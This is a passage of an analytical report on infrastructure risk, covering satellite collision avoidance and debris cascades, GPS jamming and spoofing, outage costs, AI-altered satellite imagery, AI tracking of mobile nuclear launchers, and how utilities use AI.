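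In its latest half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 such manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. A single Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 of them, about ten a day.

Starlink satellites made 50,666 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the half-year to November 2024 and 144,404 in the next, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The increase does not reflect crowding alone, because SpaceX had also begun to move its satellites at a lower estimated risk, according to de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. SpaceX now acts when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000.

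Even a strict limit leaves some risk. If a large fleet's satellites take no action in a million close approaches a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision, there would be one collision every ten years on average, even if the operator always followed the limit.

### Why doubling the satellites quadruples the risk

Thiele and colleagues model satellites as gas molecules, with N satellites moving at random through a shell of volume V. Two satellites collide if one passes through a target area A around the other, and their typical relative speed is v. Each satellite sweeps through a volume of A × v per second, which contains on average A × v × N/V other satellites. Multiplying by N, and halving to avoid counting each pair twice, gives a collision rate of ½N²Av/V. If no satellite steers to avoid collisions, doubling the number of satellites in the same shell therefore quadruples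 the collision rate.

In 2025, Starlink's main shell, at an altitude of about 550 km, held some 3,600 satellites in 18 billion cubic kilometres. Thiele and colleagues count any pass within about 10 metres as a possible collision, which gives each satellite a collision cross-section of about 300 square metres. This cross-section sweeps through some 260 cubic kilometres a day, so the shell would have one possible collision about every 11 days. Doubling the number of satellites to 7,200 would shorten that interval to 2.7 days.

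Collision risk also depends on where the satellites are. The number of tracked objects in low orbit grew from about 13,700 in 2019 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Gizmodo. If the objects had spread out evenly and their sizes had not changed, the rate of unmanaged collisions would have roughly tripled. Thiele and colleagues estimate that it rose more than twentyfold, because operators packed large new satellites into a few thin shells.

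### How debris can breed debris

A collision breaks two trackable objects into thousands of fragments, some of which may hit other satellites and create more. The NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais argued in 1978 that this chain of collisions could become self-sustaining. The chain is a branching process like those that describe power failures, except that the atmosphere removes fragments by slowing them until they fall. A fragment at 500 km falls within a few years, while one at 1,000 km can stay in orbit for decades.

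Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, estimate that the breakup of a satellite produces about 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. At 10 km per second, a 0.7 kg fragment can destroy an 850 kg satellite. If each of the 112 fragments has more than about a 0.9% chance of destroying a satellite before it falls out of orbit, each breakup causes more than one further breakup on average, which Lewis and Kessler call a runaway environment. They also define a lower "unstable" threshold, above which debris increases but eventually levels off.

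Using the March 2025 catalogue, they found that nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km had passed the runaway threshold. Thiele and colleagues estimate that the resulting chain reaction of collisions would take decades to centuries to develop. The model also assumes that operators keep replacing the satellites they lose.

Lewis, who co-wrote the study, has since argued in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) that its model was probably too pessimistic because it assumed that no satellite can dodge, when Starlink satellites clearly can. This objection matters most around 550 km, where Starlinks dominated the count. It matters less between 800 and 970 km, which a 2001 study had already placed above the threshold using the 1999 catalogue, long before Starlink. The 2001 result depended on counting abandoned rocket stages, but the 2025 result at these altitudes does not.

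Orbital records contain too few collisions to show how crowding affects collision risk. Two intact satellites have hit each other by accident only once, in 2009, when the active Iridium 33 and the dead Cosmos 2251 produced more than 2,000 trackable fragments. Seventeen years without another such collision are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any constant rate up to about one every six years. But the rate has not been constant, because the number of satellites and the ability to steer them have both changed.

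The 112-fragment figure is the median of six cases, which include weapons tests and laboratory impacts and range from 25 to 145 fragments. With 25 fragments, the runaway threshold would be about four and a half times higher. Lewis and Kessler suspect this lowest case is unrepresentative because part of the satellite may have escaped the impact. They have no comparable data on how rocket stages break up.

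### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues estimate how soon a serious collision could occur if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. They add up the collision rates for all tracked objects in low orbit and convert the total into an expected time until a collision, which they call the CRASH Clock. It was 164 days in January 2018 and 2.5 days on 4 May 2026.

If the expected wait for a possible collision is τ days, the chance of at least one within t days is 1 − e^(−t/τ). When τ is 2.5, the chance is about 6% during a four-hour outage and about 33% during a 24-hour outage, the length of Microsoft's in November. In 2018, the chance over 24 hours was below 1%.

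These figures are the chances of a dangerous pass, which may not end in an impact. The standard calculation counts passes within 10 metres between two satellites or rocket stages, 5 metres between one of these and a fragment, and 10 centimetres between two fragments. Thiele and colleagues chose these wide distances because many satellites have long solar panels and could tumble if nobody controlled them. Halving the two larger distances makes the expected wait for a dangerous pass about four times longer.

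| Version of the clock | January 2018 | 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, since revised | 121 days | 2.8 days | None |
| Revised, 10 metres between satellites | 164 days | 5.5 days | 2.5 days |
| Revised, 4.8 metres between satellites | 701 days | 23 days | None given |

The authors revised the clock's method after comments from other researchers, so the first version's 2.8 days is not comparable with the current 2.5. Under the revised method, the waiting time has more than halved since 2025. Both revised versions show a thirtyfold fall between 2018 and June 2025. In Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions*, Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who did not work on the study, says the trend matters more than the exact number.

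The clock is calculated as if satellites were spread at random within each shell, but operators arrange them to stay apart. Thiele and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by simulating the actual orbits without manoeuvres, and found close passes about as often as the formula predicts, to within a factor of two. In one run, a fragment passed within 30 metres of a satellite in the first three hours. The clock is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out debris too small to track.

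A more basic criticism is that satellites are unlikely to all lose the ability to manoeuvre at the same time. The clock's own web page, the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*, calls a complete stop to manoeuvres hypothetical. But a faulty update that disabled only SpaceX's fleet could create most of the risk, because Starlink satellites were involved in more than 90% of the expected dangerous passes in June 2025. Other operators could still steer around the disabled satellites.

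The clock measures the time to a first collision, not to the runaway chain of collisions that Kessler described. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Satellites would keep working afterwards but face a higher risk of damage.

### When two automatic systems dodge

Nobody could plan a manoeuvre by hand every 76 seconds, so software has to do most of this work. A fixed rule that compares the probability of a collision with a limit would be enough, so the software need not be AI. Rosengren expects the work of checking and responding to close approaches to grow very fast, for the same arithmetical reason that collisions do, so operators have a motive to automate more of it.

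Two such systems can conflict if both satellites respond to a warning by climbing, which may put them on a new collision course. SpaceX avoids this by agreeing in advance who moves when. A satellite that crosses a Starlink shell has the first chance to move, and SpaceX acts closer to the time of the pass if the risk remains. Outside these agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in half a year. Conflicts are probably rare now because one side usually stays on course, but that will happen less often when several large fleets steer automatically.

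Known failures mostly involved missing information. In 2019, a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid the rising risk of a collision between a Starlink and an ESA satellite, and ESA had to move its satellite. Thiele and colleagues attribute the 2009 collision mainly to operators knowing too little about each other's plans. SpaceX complains that some operators announce manoeuvres late or publish impossible trajectories, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predicted paths nor contact details. An AI system that made decisions faster would still lack this information.

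Manoeuvres can also make the next collision prediction less accurate. One study that Thiele and colleagues cite found errors of up to 40 km in a satellite's published position just after it had moved. An automatic system that reacts to such an error may move its satellite again unnecessarily and create new errors for other operators.

### A million data centres in orbit

AI also increases the demand for satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data centres in a project called Starmind. The FCC approved the request on 25 November over objections from Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026).

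According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan*, the approval requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. The FCC accepted the debris plan only for orbits below 600 km. SpaceX must submit a final plan before it uses higher orbits, where four of the six approved shells lie.

If SpaceX spread the first 100,000 satellites evenly over six shells the size of the one at 550 km and none of them steered, the formula above predicts that two would pass within 10 metres of each other about every two hours. The real figure would depend on how the satellites were arranged and how far they could drift. SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind satellites will weigh 3,000 kg and have an area of 800 square metres, so a 10-metre margin would be too small for them.

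SpaceX promises to test each satellite in a low orbit before raising it, to equip every satellite to avoid collisions, and to bring them down under control. Lewis's 2026 study allows generously for such measures, assuming that manoeuvres remove 99% of the collision risk, that only 1% of satellites fail, and that each fleet has an otherwise empty orbit to itself. Nine of the 16 existing or planned fleets still exceed one of the two thresholds under at least one plausible design, and Starmind exceeds the runaway threshold.

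After Lewis published this in July, the FCC approved a maximum altitude of 1,002 km, about half what SpaceX had first requested. The lower orbits help, but probably not enough. Lewis puts the runaway threshold at 700 km altitude at about 17,000 satellites like today's Starlinks, so Starmind could stay below it there if SpaceX placed only a small fraction of the million satellites near that altitude.

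Whether a constellation exceeds the thresholds depends on more than its size. In the same study, a planned Starlink phone network of 15,000 satellites stays below both thresholds, while a European fleet of 528 in higher orbits exceeds the unstable threshold. Lewis also explains that a plan can satisfy a regulator and still fail his test because regulators usually assess the risk from a single satellite. They also count that satellite's risk of hitting large objects as zero for as long as it can steer.

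Starmind may never reach a million satellites. Amazon, a competitor, called it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". If each satellite worked for five years, a fleet of that size would need 200,000 replacements a year. If 1% of those failed, they would add about 2,000 dead satellites a year for the others to avoid.

### Access to the controls

A cyberattack could cause the loss of control that the CRASH Clock assumes, as could a bad software update or an exceptionally strong solar storm (Stuff, 2026). The 2022 Viasat attack disabled customers' modems but left the satellite working, so it is weak evidence about attacks on satellite controls.

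AI could help an attacker break into the ground stations and office networks used to command satellites. Good scores on AISI's cyber ranges suggest that a model could carry out the first steps of such an attack, but the ranges do not test whether it could take over a fleet. One operator runs about two thirds of the active satellites in low orbit. If those satellites share software or a control network, a single break-in could reach many of them.

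### A solar storm as a common cause

A severe solar storm could disrupt collision avoidance without any attacker. It heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on satellites by an amount that is hard to predict. According to studies that Thiele and colleagues summarise, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred to hold their altitude during the three-day storm of May 2024, the strongest in decades. The unpredictable drag and the many manoeuvres made collision risks very difficult to assess during the storm and afterwards.

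In such conditions, a satellite's position can be uncertain by several kilometres. A manoeuvre that would normally make a 50-metre pass safe may then have no benefit, or may bring the two objects closer together. Operators kept control of their satellites during the 2024 storm, so it is an example of poor position information, not of the complete loss of collision avoidance that the clock assumes. The extra drag also has the benefit of bringing debris down sooner.

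The same storm can disturb navigation satellite signals and drive damaging currents through long power lines, so it can disrupt both systems when people might otherwise use one to help restore the other. Because satellites and the grid depend on each other, an outage that an operator could end in hours on a normal day might last much longer. The CRASH Clock shows how quickly collision risk grows with each extra day.

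The geomagnetic storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense as the one in 2024. It consisted of two storms a few days apart, so in a repeat, the second could hit before operators had worked out where their satellites were after the first.

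## What the record shows about satellite navigation, timing and imagery

A solar storm can disturb navigation signals across the world for a few days. Armed forces disturb them every day over smaller areas, mostly near wars, and airlines and shipping firms now record much of the damage.

### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Along with the time, each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a receiver can work out how far away each satellite is from the delay of its signal. But the cheap clock in a phone may be wrong by far more than a microsecond. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside the three coordinates of its position. Each satellite i provides one equation:

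ρᵢ = dᵢ + c × b

Here dᵢ is the true distance to the satellite, c is the speed of light, b is the receiver's clock error, and ρᵢ is the apparent distance calculated from the signal's delay. Four satellites provide four equations, which is enough to solve for position and time together.

If one signal arrives a microsecond late, the distance to that satellite is wrong by 300 metres, and the position can shift by a similar amount. If every signal is a microsecond late, the whole delay goes into b, so the position stays right but the clock is wrong by a microsecond. A fault can therefore disrupt a phone network without any driver noticing. This happened on 26 January 2016, when the US Air Force retired an old satellite and a software error made other GPS satellites broadcast a time correction that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, equivalent to a distance of nearly 4 km. Positions stayed accurate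 because the error affected only the conversion to civil time, but telecoms equipment raised alarms for hours and the BBC's digital radio was interrupted.

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive extremely weak. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to a couple of light bulbs. Because radio power falls with the square of distance, a signal from a transmitter 20 km away arrives a million times stronger than one sent at the same power from a satellite 20,000 km away. A jammer can therefore drown out the satellite signal with noise. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals with altered timing, which cause the receiver to calculate a false position or time. Spoofing is more dangerous because jamming usually sets off a warning, while a false position may not.

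### Aircraft

The most consistent data come from aircraft systems that automatically log each loss of GPS. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that airlines sharing such data with IATA, their trade association, had 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. Growth seems to have slowed sharply in 2025, though that year's figure is provisional and late data may raise it.

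Crew reports of interference have risen faster than recorded signal losses. According to IATA (2026), reported jamming increased by 67% and reported spoofing by 193% between 2023 and 2025, while the recorded loss rate rose by 43%. Spoofing may explain part of the gap, since a spoofed receiver still has a signal and may not log a loss. IATA is only now developing a way to identify spoofing in the recorded data. Crews may also be reporting interference more often. In IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025), crews filed 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, roughly one report for every 50 or more recorded losses. The two programmes cover different flights, but with so few events reported, a small change in pilots' reporting habits could look like a large change in interference.

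The regional figures below come from four sources. Defence Matters summarises a report by Baltic and other European governments, and bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026) cites Latvia's air navigation provider. The other two are Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) and GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*.

| Region | Period | Recorded interference |
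|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea region | January to April 2025 | 122,607 flights by 365 airlines |
| Latvia | January to May 2026 | 510 cases, 4.5% fewer than a year earlier |
| Finland | January and February 2026 | 421 cases, compared with 1,704 in all of 2025 |
| Indian airports | Since 2023 | Almost 2,000 incidents |

In April 2025, 27.4% of flights in the Baltic region experienced satellite navigation interference. Latvia recorded 26 cases in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and 1,276 in 2025. Finland's daily rate in early 2026 was about 50% above its 2025 average, while Latvia's fell slightly, so the trend varies across the region.

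The counts of affected flights are hard to combine. Hunt cites an estimate by the researcher Benoit Figuet that interference affects about 900 flights a day, apparently worldwide. The figures in the Baltic report alone work out to more than 1,000 a day a year earlier, so the two must define an affected flight differently. The often-quoted figure of 40% of European flights, which BTA attributes to EU Commissioner Andrius Kubilius, is the share that operate in affected zones, and many of those flights may have had no trouble.

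Geography explains some of the variation. According to ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*, the two main sources of GPS disruption in the region are Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. Their signals travel in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth shields Tallinn Airport while aircraft high above it lose GPS. An aircraft at 10 km is in the line of sight of transmitters up to about 360 km away.

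#### What happens in the cockpit

Many aircraft systems besides the map use GPS. Hunt describes maps that jump by miles, clocks that show the wrong time, and ground-warning systems that sound "pull up" alerts when the aircraft is at a safe height. Some pilots switch off the warnings. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will stop trusting the warnings. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, many receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover after the interference ended.

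Interference with satellite navigation also affects air traffic control. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety regulator (EASA) and the body that coordinates European air traffic (EUROCONTROL), lists climbs without a controller's clearance among the effects. Airlines fall back on ground-based radio beacons when GPS fails, but the plan reports that in very severe cases interference has disrupted the flights that calibrate those beacons. The plan assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and aims to contain it for at least three years.

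So far the backups have mostly worked. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a lower rate than in 2024. By IATA's measure, airlines based in the Middle East and North Africa, one of the worst regions for GPS interference, have had no passenger deaths since 2019. The closest thing to a disaster caused by losing GPS was the Azerbaijan Airlines crash of December 2024, which killed 38 people. The pilots had lost GPS and could not land at their planned airport, but the loss of GPS was not the main cause. Russia's president later acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

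The evidence for one famous case is much weaker. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* repeats the claim that suspected jamming forced the European Commission president's plane to circle for nearly an hour over Bulgaria in 2025. But the tracking service Flightradar24 found that the flight took about nine minutes longer than scheduled and that the plane reported good GPS reception throughout.

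### Ships

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 caused the largest recorded disruption to satellite navigation at sea. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the shipping analysts Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by interference around the Persian Gulf in the first day. Some ships' systems wrongly showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 interference events on 655 ships by 3 March, each typically lasting three or four hours.

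An expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure must include ships at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British centre that relays warnings to merchant ships, recorded only about 1,450 complete passages through the strait between 28 February and 6 August, or nine a day, and ships that had switched off their tracking signals could not account for the difference. In August, UKMTO judged that interference was below its March peak and that missiles and drones were the greater concern.

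Jamming can stop traffic or run a ship aground even without a war. In October 2025 Qatar told all vessels to suspend navigation because of what it called a technical fault in GPS, and partly lifted the ban two days later. The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025) also reports that the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and many people blamed jamming. The ship could not leave for more than a month.

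None of these incidents has a documented link to AI. A jammer needs a radio transmitter but no machine learning. Careen's IATA presentation, *Safety and Operations Update*, attributes the increase to electronic warfare, deliberate jamming and spoofing, and cheap personal devices. The most likely connection to AI seems to be indirect. Armed forces jam GPS partly to stop drones, so if AI makes attack drones cheaper or more numerous, civilians may lose the signal more often. Drones that steer by comparing camera images with a stored map would eventually make such jamming less useful, but nobody has measured either effect.

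### How long local clocks last

When the satellite signal disappears, equipment that needs the time runs on its own clock, a mode engineers call holdover. A clock that runs fast or slow by a constant fraction y is off by y × t after time t. A rate error of one part in 10 billion adds up to 8.6 microseconds a day.

The table applies this formula to illustrative errors for a good quartz clock in a temperature-controlled case, a rubidium atomic clock and a caesium atomic clock. The grid limits are those given earlier from the UN table. The phone limit is the international standard for networks whose masts alternate between sending and receiving on one frequency, as most 5G networks do. The trading limit comes from the EU's rule for high-frequency trading.

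| Use and largest tolerable error | Quartz, 1 part in 10 billion | Rubidium, 1 in 100 billion | Caesium, 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a break in a power line, 1 microsecond | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 5G phone masts, 1.5 microseconds | 4 hours | 42 hours | 17 days |
| Grid phasor measurements, 4.6 microseconds | 13 hours | 5 days | 53 days |
| High-frequency trading, 100 microseconds | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

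Real clocks keep better or worse time depending on their age and temperature. The main lesson is the order in which systems would fail. Phone masts with quartz clocks could start to interfere with one another within hours, while an exchange could keep trading for weeks. Some older phone networks need only a steady frequency and would keep working much longer. Some operators send time to their masts by cable from a central atomic clock. A grid that loses its phasor measurements still delivers power, but its operators see less of what is happening and take longer to find a broken line.

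Holdover also depends on the equipment detecting the loss. A spoofer who shifts the time slowly enough can pull the local clock along with the false signal, so the backup is already wrong when holdover begins.

### What a national outage would cost

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), by the research institute RTI, is the main US estimate of what a GPS outage would cost. RTI interviewed experts in ten industries and asked what each industry would lose in a 30-day outage, given the alternatives it could use. The estimated loss was about $1 billion a day, or $30 billion in total. An outage in the spring planting season would add about $15 billion, because many farmers steer their machinery by GPS. Shipping would lose about $10 billion and telecommunications nearly as much. The loss in finance would be negligible, which fits the ability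 of trading clocks to keep accurate time for long periods without GPS.

In a 2023 estimate for the UK government, the consultancy London Economics put the cost of a one-day outage at £1.4 billion and of a seven-day outage at £7.6 billion. The average daily cost is therefore lower over a week, so multiplying the one-day figure by 30 would exaggerate the cost of a month-long outage. The National's report of the November 2026 hearing gives £1.4 billion a day, which is probably the 2023 figure and not a new estimate.

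RTI's $1 billion loss was about 2% of US daily economic output at the time of its study, while the £1.4 billion loss is around 20% of Britain's. Britain is unlikely to depend on satellites ten times as much as the US, and the difference comes largely from which losses the studies include. In London Economics' earlier 2017 study, road transport, shipping and the emergency and justice services accounted for 88% of the loss, much of it from drivers' lost time and slower emergency responses. RTI's study covered ten industries, which did not include aviation or the emergency services.

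Both estimates add up losses industry by industry, so they largely leave out failures that spread from one industry to another, such as a power cut that lasts longer because repair crews have no phones. These failures may add little to the cost of a short outage, but they could account for the largest part of the cost of a month-long one, and neither total sets an upper limit on those losses.

### What AI changes in satellite imagery

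AI has made it faster to search satellite images. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), at the University of Missouri, trained a neural network to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in images of about 90,000 square kilometres. People took 42 minutes to check the network's suggestions, compared with 60 hours to search by eye, with about the same accuracy. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used a similar approach on five years of images of coastal waters and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Such methods could also help find ships whose reported positions are false because of spoofing.

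AI can also fabricate satellite images. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography?*, showed that a neural network could draw convincing satellite pictures of a neighbourhood in Tacoma with buildings in the style of Seattle or Beijing. Such pictures have since appeared in war. In March 2026 AFP reported that an Iranian newspaper had posted a satellite image that appeared to show a wrecked US radar site in Qatar, and that researchers had identified it as an AI-altered version of an older picture. Governments that buy images directly from satellite companies can check such a claim quickly, so the public is easier to fool than military staff. There is no documented case of an AI-made satellite image leading an infrastructure operator or a government to take a harmful decision.

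The third change is that many users are starting to rely on the same models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations (2025) condenses a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land into 64 numbers. Others can use these numbers to map crops, floods or buildings without processing the original images. If the model represents a type of terrain wrongly, every map made from its numbers may repeat the error, and two maps that seem to confirm each other may agree only because they share it.

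No one has documented serious harm from an inherited error of this kind. But errors have spread through shared map data without AI. Sandy Island, supposedly a strip of land in the Coral Sea, appeared on Google's maps and in scientific databases until 2012, when an Australian research ship sailed there and found open water more than a kilometre deep. The databases' entries came from one another or a common source, so their agreement was no evidence that the island existed.

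### Could AI expose mobile nuclear launchers?

Some countries put nuclear missiles on trucks, so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are weakening this protection. Others, including Geist and Lohn (2018) in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, have considered how AI could weaken it further.

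The argument starts from the premise that a mobile launcher survives because the enemy does not know where it is. This is hard to dispute, since the truck carrying the missile cannot withstand a nearby nuclear explosion as a buried silo might. But the premise applies only to part of most arsenals. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate even if it lost every truck.

The second premise is that sensors can watch the launchers often enough. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, and there are many more of them than a decade ago. Lieber and Press modelled how satellites and drones could cover the roads of North Korea. Russia and China are far larger, and drones could not fly over them safely. Launchers can also wait in tunnels until a satellite has passed. A launcher travelling at 40 km an hour can be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position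 after 30 minutes out of view.

Next, software must recognise launchers among other vehicles. AI matters most at this step because no human staff could examine every image in time. But launchers are rare, so even good software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 similar-looking lorries, and the software recognises 99% of launchers and mislabels 1% of lorries. It will flag 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Repeated observation can remove many of these false alarms, but decoys add more. The Missouri result is only partial evidence that software can recognise launchers, because air defence sites have a distinctive layout and stay in one place.

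The fourth premise is that the attacker can hit a launcher before it moves away. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launcher drives at 40 km an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, covering the circle takes at least 16 warheads. The attacker needs fewer if the launcher has to stay on a few roads, or if the attacker can update the missile's aim in flight.

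In conventional war, attackers have struggled to destroy mobile missile launchers. In 1991, coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile forces. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* later found no firm proof that these strikes had destroyed any mobile launchers, as opposed to decoys or other vehicles. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but so have methods of deception. Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could also help the side that hides, for example by designing decoys to fool the other side's software.

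Finally, the attacker's leaders must believe that they could bear whatever retaliation remains, so the strike must be almost perfectly reliable. If an attack has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.6%. Raising that chance to 90% requires a 99.9% probability of destroying each launcher. Missile defences might stop a few surviving missiles, which would lower the required probability. But an attacker cannot rehearse such a strike against a real opponent, and a single flaw in the tracking software could leave many launchers intact at once. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) also doubt that AI will make a disarming strike practical.

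The objections are strong against the claim that AI will soon make a successful first strike possible, but weaker against the claim that AI could make nuclear war more likely, because fear of such a strike may be enough to raise the risk. Geist and Lohn point out that a country that merely believes its launchers are exposed might spread them out in a crisis, build more, or plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack. Each of these steps raises the risk of an accident or a launch on a false alarm. All of this reasoning rests on models and past wars, since governments keep their real tracking abilities secret. A country that fears for its launchers has no better evidence about its rival's software than outside researchers do.

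## Surveys and grid records on AI inside infrastructure

Companies that run power, water, transport and communications also use AI, and the data centres behind it draw large amounts of electricity from the grid. Surveys give a rough idea of how many operators use AI, while grid records show much more precisely what happens when data centres suddenly stop drawing power.

An AI system can advise people, for example by warning that a transformer is overheating so that an engineer can decide whether to disconnect it, or it can control equipment, for example by opening the breaker itself. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes how American operators use AI, from dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. A survey may count all of these as "using AI", although a misleading dashboard is usually less dangerous than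 a wrong command.

### How many operators use AI

Mukkamala, who runs a security company, says in *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover* that about 81% of North American utilities use "AI-related technologies". He does not name a survey, so readers cannot tell who answered or what counted as AI.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how it is defined. In a survey of more than 450 telecoms professionals that the chip maker Nvidia published in 2025, 97% said their companies were adopting or assessing AI, but only 49% said they were actively using it. Nvidia sells AI hardware, and people with an interest in AI are more likely to answer its questions. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys random samples of firms with at least ten employees, and found that 20% of these firms used AI in 2025, including 55% of those with 250 or more employees. Most large utilities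 may well use AI by now, but Eurostat's figure would include a water company that uses a chatbot only to write newsletters.

The best data on whether AI gives advice or takes control come from finance. Of the 118 firms that answered a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% used AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The firms classified their own systems, and the figures are two years old. There seems to be no comparable breakdown for power or water. If those industries are similar, most of their AI gives advice, but even a few autonomous systems could matter if they control important equipment.

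In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed federal agencies' assessments of AI risk in every critical infrastructure sector. Most of the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully estimated both the probability and the size of the possible harm.

The FAA's new flight-routing tool is for planning air traffic. Planners change routes and departure times to prevent congestion, while human controllers keep aircraft apart. A planning tool can still affect safety if people routinely accept its suggestions. For example, if it sent too many flights towards one sector, controllers would have to delay or divert them.

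Google first used AI to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and in 2018 it let the AI apply them directly. The ordinary control system checks each command against safety limits, and staff can switch the AI off. In South Australia, Tesla's Autobidder software decides when the large Hornsdale battery buys and sells power. Both systems work within narrow limits, so they are weak evidence that operators would let AI run a whole grid.

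### What AI has improved

Better forecasts let grid operators keep less reserve power running and anticipate shortages. In 2019 Britain's grid operator reported that machine learning, developed with the Alan Turing Institute, had made its solar forecasts 33% more accurate. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using an AI model routinely in 2025 and reported that it beat the centre's physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures.

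However, average accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will perform on the days that matter most for catastrophic risk. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the leading AI models forecast record heat, cold and wind less accurately than a physics-based model. The AI models tended to underestimate events more extreme than any in their training data. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, expect the same weakness in AI that runs infrastructure, because cascading failures can create conditions that were absent from its training data. They propose four levels of human oversight, depending on how complex the task is and how bad a mistake would be.

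Some of the best measurements of faster fault detection come from conventional automation. The US Department of Energy studied 266 operations of systems that locate a fault on a local grid, isolate it and reroute power around it. The systems reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45% per outage, and the total time customers spent without power by up to 51%. These results show that fast automatic control can contain a failure. They are also a benchmark for AI, since a utility gains little from a more complex controller unless it performs better.

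Google's cooling system cut cooling energy use by about 12% at first and about 30% after some months. Google measured these savings itself and profits from AI, but energy meter readings are less open to interpretation than survey answers.

### Dependence in both directions

*Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how AI and infrastructure are coming to depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing power, transport and communications, while data centres need electricity, water and telecoms links. The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. It argues that safeguards will be much harder to add once AI is built into everything.

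Such a loop could delay recovery from a blackout. Suppose a grid operator needs an AI service to plan the restart, and the service runs in a data centre that has lost power. Backup generators would normally keep the data centre running for many hours, so the problem would arise only in a long blackout or if the telecoms link failed first. An operator can avoid it by keeping a simpler planning tool in its own control room, along with staff who know how to use it.

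Pendleton and colleagues expect such staff to become scarcer as AI replaces workers, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. This matters because engineers manually repaired all six of the large outages described earlier. Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Grid operators may lose skill more slowly than these doctors if they practise emergencies on simulators, or faster because real emergencies are rare.

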